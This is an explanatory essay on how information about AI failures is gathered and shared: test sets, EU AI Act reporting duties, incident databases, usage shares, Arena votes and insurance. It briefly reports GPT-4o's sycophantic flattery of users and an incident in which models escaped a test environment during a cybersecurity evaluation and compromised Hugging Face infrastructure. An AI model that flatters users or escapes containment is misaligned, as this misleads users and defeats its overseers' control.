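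Much of what the designers sensed could have gone into a test. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had turned that work into a test for new releases. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The company admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority. The tests had fallen behind how people used the product, which fits Hayek's claim about change.

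Still, the designers noticed something wrong before anyone had named it, and some of them were thinking about tone and style rather than sycophancy. Their tacit knowledge was most valuable then. Once the fault had a name, OpenAI could test every release for it, but that test is little help in finding the next unnamed fault. OpenAI expects real use to keep revealing problems that its tests miss.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is easier to see afterwards. Whether a vague warning should stop a release depends on how often such warnings are wrong, which OpenAI's account leaves out. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. The chance that an update they feel uneasy about is faulty is then

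**0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%**

That is easily enough to justify another week of testing on a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, has 500 million weekly users. But a company that cancelled every update its testers felt uneasy about would cancel more than three good updates for each faulty one. OpenAI has since committed to using such judgments to block releases, even when the numbers look good.

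### Turning past failures into a local test set

Any deployer can do what OpenAI did after the rollback and write tests for failures that have already happened. The result is a local test set, made up of items from the deployer's own work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, covers much of the method for teams that use AI to write software. A clinic could adapt it in six steps:

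1. Whenever the clerk corrects a form, save the image, the model's answer, the right answer, and the versions of the model and its instructions.
2. Find out where the error arose. Jarmak concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, and at a clinic the scanner might be cutting off the margin.
3. Group the cases by cause and name each group. A single early mistake can produce several visible ones, so counting the visible errors can exaggerate the number of separate faults.
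4. Write a rule for marking each kind of answer, and have two people apply it separately to the same sample.
5. Add a random sample of forms, most of which the system will have handled correctly.
6. Before changing the model or its instructions, run the old and new versions several times on the whole set.

Having two people mark the same answers shows whether the clinic has really managed to write its rule down. Jarmak gives an example in which two markers both pass 85 of 100 answers, both fail 5 and disagree about the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90 answers, so they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time if they handed out their passes and fails at random. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

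**kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44**

The reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them failed, so their rule for what counts as a failure still depends heavily on who applies it.

The random sample and the rerun of the old model guard against a bias in favour of the new one. Suppose the old model fails 30% of the time on each of 100 difficult forms, and the clerk saves the 30 or so forms it fails on. If the clinic runs the same model again on those forms, it will fail on only about nine. A new model that also failed on nine would be no better, but it would look like a great improvement unless the clinic had rerun the old one.

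Rerunning the saved cases can't reveal errors that only the new model makes. If two models always fail on 5% of forms each, but never on the same ones, the old model will fail every saved case and the new one will pass them all. The random sample is meant to catch the new model's errors, and it needs to be large because failures are rare. In another of Jarmak's examples, 100 items drawn in their natural proportions contain only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A tester can instead take 40 items each from the routine, borderline and defective cases, but must reweight the results to get an overall rate, as with the slices in a benchmark.

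Even a careful local test set leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The clerk in the earlier example caught 72 of 80 misread forms and had no idea that the other eight existed. The clinic can estimate how many she missed by asking a second person to check the same 1,000 forms without seeing her corrections. Suppose the second person finds 60 errors, 54 of which the clerk had also found. If the two searched independently, the total is about

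**72 × 60 / 54 = 80**

Together they found 78 errors, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same errors. For instance, if neither knows a code that one nurse uses, neither will notice when the model gets it wrong.

The set also omits reasons that nobody recorded. A log may show that the clerk changed "1" to "current user", but not whether the model misread the digit or didn't know the code. A misread digit may need a sharper scan or a better model, while an unknown code needs one sentence of instructions. The clerk probably knew the reason when she made the change, but she may not remember it six months later.

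### Why people keep failures to themselves

A clinic can benefit from its own test set without showing it to anyone. Reporting a fault takes time and mostly benefits other clinics. If a clinic spends two hours describing a fault well enough for a stranger to reproduce it, and the report saves each of 499 other clinics half an hour, those clinics save about 250 hours in total. The reporting clinic benefits only if the developer then fixes the fault.

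Reporting can also bring blame. A clinic that reports a wrong HIV result admits that it relied on the system and that nobody caught the error in time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the aims of incident reporting as including both early warning and accountability for providers and, to some extent, users. These aims can conflict, because people who expect a report to count against them have a reason not to send it. American aviation deals with this by having pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes names, instead of to the regulator that could punish them.

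Confidentiality is another obstacle to reporting, since the clearest proof of a fault may be a patient's record. If staff know what triggers the failure, they can often make up a substitute, such as a form for an imaginary patient with the date written vertically. But if the failure depends on a smudge or a combination of entries that nobody has identified, the made-up form may not reproduce it, and only the real one would convince the developer.

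Many faults also never seem worth reporting. A clerk who corrects a date in five seconds considers the problem solved. The better she is at fixing such errors, the fewer her manager can report, although her corrections would be the most useful records for other clinics.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The law can require people to report when they have little to gain from it. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include those used in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

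*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of a high-risk AI system to monitor it, give relevant information to its provider, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. Deployers follow the provider's instructions when monitoring, so they may look mainly for problems the provider already expected.

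*Article 73*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Providers must report within 15 days of when they, or in some cases the deployer, become aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which helps when nobody yet understands the cause. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, some of which may come from deployers.

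The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The table follows the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system and inform the provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Article 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | 2 August 2026 |
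| Article 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The difference arises because the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 26 but not the other two articles, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Providers' duties have therefore started more than a year before deployers will have any duty under the Act to tell them about failures. It is unclear how much practical effect the providers' duties have in the meantime, since the rules that define a high-risk system are also in Chapter III.

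Even when all the duties apply, they will cover little of what a clinic's staff know. Software that copies forms into a database may not count as high-risk. If it does, the definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces much of this definition. A misread date that the clerk corrects is none of these. For AI systems that are themselves medical devices, Article 73 covers only the breaches of fundamental-rights law, although device law has its own reporting rules. Less serious failures could still reach the provider through ordinary monitoring, but the provider decides how to collect them.

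The original Act would have let the Commission impose one template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can design monitoring to suit their own organisations. This flexibility may make it harder to pool records from different providers. If one company records the model version and another doesn't, nobody can combine their records to find out whether a fault came with an update.

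Reports also reach EU bodies more readily than they get back to national authorities and deployers. National authorities must pass them to the Commission. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, many of its reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The AI Office then informs the authority where the provider or its representative is based, which may be in a different country. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action, but it doesn't require anyone to send the report itself to other deployers who might have the same problem.

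There is little evidence so far about how well this will work. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summer 2026 review, reports that the final guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025, had still not been published. It lists eight countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point for the Act, three of them provisionally.

In one known disclosure to the AI Office, the developer OpenAI reported an accident involving its own models. In July 2026, the models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI also told the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Unlike this incident, most failures at a clinic are easy to overlook, and the developer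 has no records of its own about them.

### Public databases and flaw disclosure

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that dates from 2020 and relies heavily on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists aligning the EU's own reporting with that monitor as one aim.

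Both collections can warn a deployer about a kind of harm it hadn't considered, but journalists seldom write about failures such as misread dates. The collections also can't show how often a system fails. A model with twelve reports in a database may be safer than one with four if people use it ten times as much. A journalist may not know which version of the model was running or what instructions it had, and without these details a deployer can't tell whether its own system would fail the same way.

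Longpre and colleagues proposed a more direct route in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from how outsiders report security holes in software. People who find a flaw would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run programmes that accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. New infrastructure would send each report to everyone it might concern, since one flaw can affect several companies' models.

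It matters who receives a report, because different models can make the same mistake. Churilov collected 104 package names that all five models had invented, so a report to one developer would not have helped users of the other four. A standard form would also prompt people for details that news stories leave out.

Longpre and colleagues were thinking mainly of outside evaluators, such as researchers who fear that probing a model will break its terms of use. The promise of legal protection removes much of that fear. It helps less when a clinic worries about its patients' privacy or its own reputation, and it doesn't help a clerk who has no time to fill in the form. The scheme would work best for failures that someone can reproduce elsewhere.

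### What developers can learn from usage records

Developers can avoid some of these obstacles by looking for failures in their own records, as OpenAI does when it searches ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar summaries and labels each group. Staff can then look for patterns without reading individual conversations. Nobody has to write a report or admit a mistake, and the developer can find patterns that no single user could see.

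The GPT-4o update shows how quickly a large pool of users can reveal a fault. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday its monitoring had revealed a fault that the A/B test on a small number of users had missed. The monitoring included user feedback among other signals, so the discovery can't be credited to automated analysis alone.

Usage records are much less helpful when a wrong answer looks right. If the model copies a nurse's "1" into the database as the number 1, another model checking the transcript won't detect the failure unless it has been told what "1" means at the clinic. It may also make the same mistakes as the first model, as Kim and colleagues found many models do. The clerk corrects the error in the clinic's database, not in a conversation with the model, so the usage records don't include her correction.

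Software could send such corrections to the developer automatically, so the clerk wouldn't have to write reports. The clinic would have to agree, and someone would have to remove patients' details first. The developer would see each change but not the reason for it, though thousands of changes from "1" to "current user" would soon suggest one. If only one nurse used the code, there might be too few corrections to notice.

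Harm that appears after a conversation ends is harder to detect. Suppose someone asks whether to resign after a quarrel with a manager, the model applauds the idea, and the person thanks it and logs off. The record shows a satisfied user, but any regret comes weeks later, and the person may never mention it to the model. OpenAI admitted in its first statement about the GPT-4o update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Linking a user's conversations over several months would reveal some later effects, but not for people who had stopped using the product.

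Medical errors can take even longer to discover. If a system misreads an HIV test in early pregnancy, the mistake may go unnoticed until the birth. By then, a deployer that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under Article 26, could already have deleted the record of what the model did.

A developer can learn about later harm by asking people what happened, as the SymptomAI researchers did, but it has to ask a great many people if the harm is rare. Suppose a model's advice normally leads to serious harm in one case in 1,000, and an update doubles that rate. A researcher would have to follow up about 23,500 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ChatGPT has far more users than that, although most might not reply. The South African registry already records how its patients' pregnancies turn out, but it follows only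 about 15,000 of them.

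## Whether any price carries information about AI failures

In the tin example, the cannery's manager affected the price by no longer buying, without reporting anything. If AI had a number that worked like this, a clinic's experience could reach other deployers even if its clerk never filled in a form.

A price can reflect AI failures only if buyers notice them, trace them to the model, bear some of the cost and can switch to another model. A clinic that never learns of a misread HIV result won't change supplier because of it, and one that blames the scanner will replace that instead of the model. If the registry pays to correct the errors, the clinic has little reason to act. If the clinic's software works with only one model, it will keep that model whatever it thinks of the results.

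The prices developers charge reflect failures only weakly. Developers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so a clinic pays as much for a misread form as for one read correctly. Prices are also falling too fast for small differences in reliability to show. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

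### Usage shares

OpenRouter passes each customer's requests to whichever of several hundred models the customer picks, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. Switching models is fairly easy there, so if buyers abandon models that fail them, the figures should show it.

Some changes in which models people use look like responses to failures. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which covers models anyone can download, shows Meta's share of tokens falling from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, following the release of Llama 4. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues found that no group of users stayed with Llama 4 Maverick, whereas about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, perhaps after finding that the alternatives did their work less well. But the researchers,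 who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, saw no requests or answers, so they couldn't check why anyone left or returned.

Shares of usage also change for reasons unrelated to failures. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Their share fell even though their weekly use nearly tripled, because use of other models grew much faster. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

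Failures can increase token usage. If a clinic runs every failed form a second time, a model that fails on 20% of forms processes about 20% more tokens than one that never fails.

The ranking also depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives both for a week in November. One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 31%. In writing software, the largest category of spending, it came sixth with 5.2% of the money, while Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 22%. Spending is closer to Hayek's price because it gives more weight to work that buyers value highly, but it also rises when a developer charges more.

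These figures reflect what programmers who buy through OpenRouter know. As Liu notes, they leave out purchases made directly from developers or through cloud platforms, and models that companies run themselves. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, so they may not know whether another would fail less often. A firm that notices a fault may also misjudge its cause, because companies that host the same open model may not deliver the same service, a problem that *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines. Switching is harder outside OpenRouter, and a company's own tests can make it harder still if it has tuned them to one model's behaviour.

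A model's usage share doesn't show why people chose or left it. If ten of a model's 1,000 clinics left because it misread vertical dates, its usage would fall by about 1%, which would be hard to notice when OpenRouter's total rose by 8% in that November week alone. Even a visible fall would be of limited help. A tin buyer needs to know only that tin has become scarcer, but a clinic needs to know why the others left, because it should probably stay if its own nurses never write dates vertically.

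### Votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Failures are easy to trace to a model because both models get the same request, with no scanner or local template that could have caused the error. But voters who don't know the right answer can only judge which reply sounds better. Users' ratings misled OpenAI about GPT-4o in the same way. Voters also lose nothing by choosing a wrong answer that they never use.

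The ranking therefore averages the preferences of people who choose to visit the site, without accounting for their reasons or the stakes, so a vote about a poem counts as much as one about a drug dose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical requests, not how well models do long tasks with real consequences.

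Developers can also influence the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model on Arena and could withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top rating would be about 20 points too high by chance. On Arena's chess-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all Arena's data. Even limited extra Arena data could improve a model's results on a test drawn from Arena by up to 112%, so a company with more data can learn better what voters like. Llama 4's loss of users suggests that success with voters doesn't guarantee success at work, though it is only one case.

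*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. It cites earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million, or about 0.02%, had the same effect. The leading models are probably so close that their order means little anyway. A price has some protection that a poll lacks, though, because anyone who wants to push up the price of tin has to buy tin.

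### Insurance premiums and exclusions

An insurance premium is a real price, and an insurer that sets it too low loses money. In its simplest form,

**premium = chance of a claim × average claim + the insurer's costs and profit**

A clinic with a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $400,000 claim would pay an annual insurance premium of $2,000 plus the insurer's costs and profit. If the premium were $3,000 with one model and $2,000 with another, the clinic could choose the safer model without knowing how either fails.

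Deployers have good reason to want such cover. Allen (2026) writes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what a customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If the clinic pays $5,000 a year in fees, it could recover at most that much of its $400,000 from the developer.

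Yet many insurers would rather exclude AI than price it. Allen reports that more than 60 filed for permission to exclude it in 2026, and that US state regulators have approved over 80% of requests to remove AI from existing policies. One insurer proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a clinic that checks every form gets the same refusal as one that checks none, so the exclusion carries no information about either. It may not even make clinics more careful, since they may not know about it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover.

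Insurers have little to base a price on. Losses from AI systems that confidently produced false content range from C$812, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely deploy AI barely appear. Public benchmark scores don't supply the missing information. Allen cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that benchmarks on which most models now score near the top, and restricted access to the newest models, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

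Deployers know much more about their own use of AI than insurers do, which can drive careful customers away from insurance. Suppose half of an insurer's clinics have a good clerk and expect to lose $1,000 a year, while the other half have no clerk and expect to lose $9,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $5,000. The clinics with a clerk may then go without insurance, which pushes the premium for the rest towards $9,000. If the insurer could check which clinics have a good clerk, the two premiums would differ by $8,000. That difference would measure the value of the clerk's work, which neither a benchmark nor the registry's error rate does.

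Insurers also have to worry about many clients failing at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, for an expected total of $1 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $2 million. If they all depend on one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Pooled losses are therefore more dangerous when failures repeat across sites, even though that repetition makes pooled reports more useful. A premium would depend on how many other customers use a model as well as how often it fails, so a popular model could cost more to insure than a less reliable one that few people use.

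A few specialised policies come closer to what Hayek had in mind. Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, the insurer and the deployer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one use, and the policy pays if the system does worse. To set the premium, Munich Re has to judge how the system will perform at that site. Such policies are still rare, and the specialist insurers Allen describes offer at most $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer.

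The market may grow, but a larger market won't necessarily have informative premiums. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom Allen quotes, expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some claims and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyberattacks. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while making only shallow checks on their customers' security. AI insurers could do the same, and employing the clerk would then do little to lower a clinic's premium.

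### Why a perfect score would discourage testing

Even a number that combined everyone's knowledge would create a problem. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue that if prices revealed everything, nobody would pay to gather information.

In their model, traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is predictable, but a trader has to pay to learn that part. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so the others can learn something by watching it. They can't learn everything, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or just a small supply. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when those who pay do no better, after the cost, than those who don't.

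If the random variation in supply disappeared, the price would give the news away to everybody. Each trader who had paid would then do better to stop. But if all of them stopped, the price would contain no news, and it would be worth somebody's while to pay again. Neither situation can last, so the market has no equilibrium. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the price must hide a certain amount:

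**hidden share = (e^(2 × a × c) − 1) / n**

The hidden share is the fraction of the variation in the news that nobody can infer from the price. It depends on the cost of the information (c), how strongly traders dislike risk (a), and the predictable variation in the return divided by the unpredictable variation (n). If a × c is 0.05 and n is 1, the hidden share is about 10.5%. Halving the cost reduces it to about 5.1%. More random variation in supply doesn't change the hidden share, because just enough additional traders buy the information to cancel the effect.

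Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning about financial markets can also be applied to benchmark scores. Suppose a clinic would spend $2,000 to test models on its own forms, and choosing the wrong model would cost $60,000. If public scores point to the wrong model one time in 20, the test is worth $3,000 on average, and the clinic should run it. If they point to the wrong model only one time in 200, the test is worth $300, and the clinic should trust the scores. But if every deployer trusted the scores, nobody would produce the knowledge that could correct them, and they could become misleading again without anyone noticing.

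Unlike a trader, a clinic will always have some reason to gather its own information, because no public score would cover failures that depend on its own habits, such as the nurses' code. The argument therefore applies mainly to general faults, such as misread vertical dates, where each clinic can wait for another to do the testing. The problem is worse among clinics than among traders, because a trader who acts on private news moves the price whether he wants to or not, while a clinic that tests five models and buys the best leaves all five scores unchanged.

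### Competition for scores

Buyers who rely on scores also affect what developers build. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, argue that competition, investment and buyers' behaviour can cause failures even when each benchmark is well designed. Their evidence is a simulation with six AI developers, 51 customer groups, 13 benchmarks, investors, a regulator and the media.

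Each simulated developer has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Scores influence which product customers choose, but their satisfaction depends on how well the product does what they need. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. Developers learn which investments raise their scores, and investors fund the developers that score well. Even if every benchmark measures exactly what its makers intended, the industry will still put too little effort into abilities that customers need.

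Dave and colleagues tested a common remedy, keeping benchmark questions secret. In runs where language models made the developers' decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, including one for clinical reasoning. That benchmark mainly tests medical knowledge, but its secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the developers had become better at. For example, if a model scores 50% on knowledge and 80% on reasoning, reducing the weight on knowledge from 65% to 45% raises its overall score from 60.5% to 66.5% without making it more useful to a doctor.

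Much of this follows from the researchers' assumptions, such as the six abilities, the customers' needs and how the secret versions differ from the public ones. The clinical gap never widened in runs that started with another set of benchmarks and used fixed rules instead of language models. Dave and colleagues say that their simulation "predicts no real market" and that it is unclear whether the result applies where companies run their own trials before buying.
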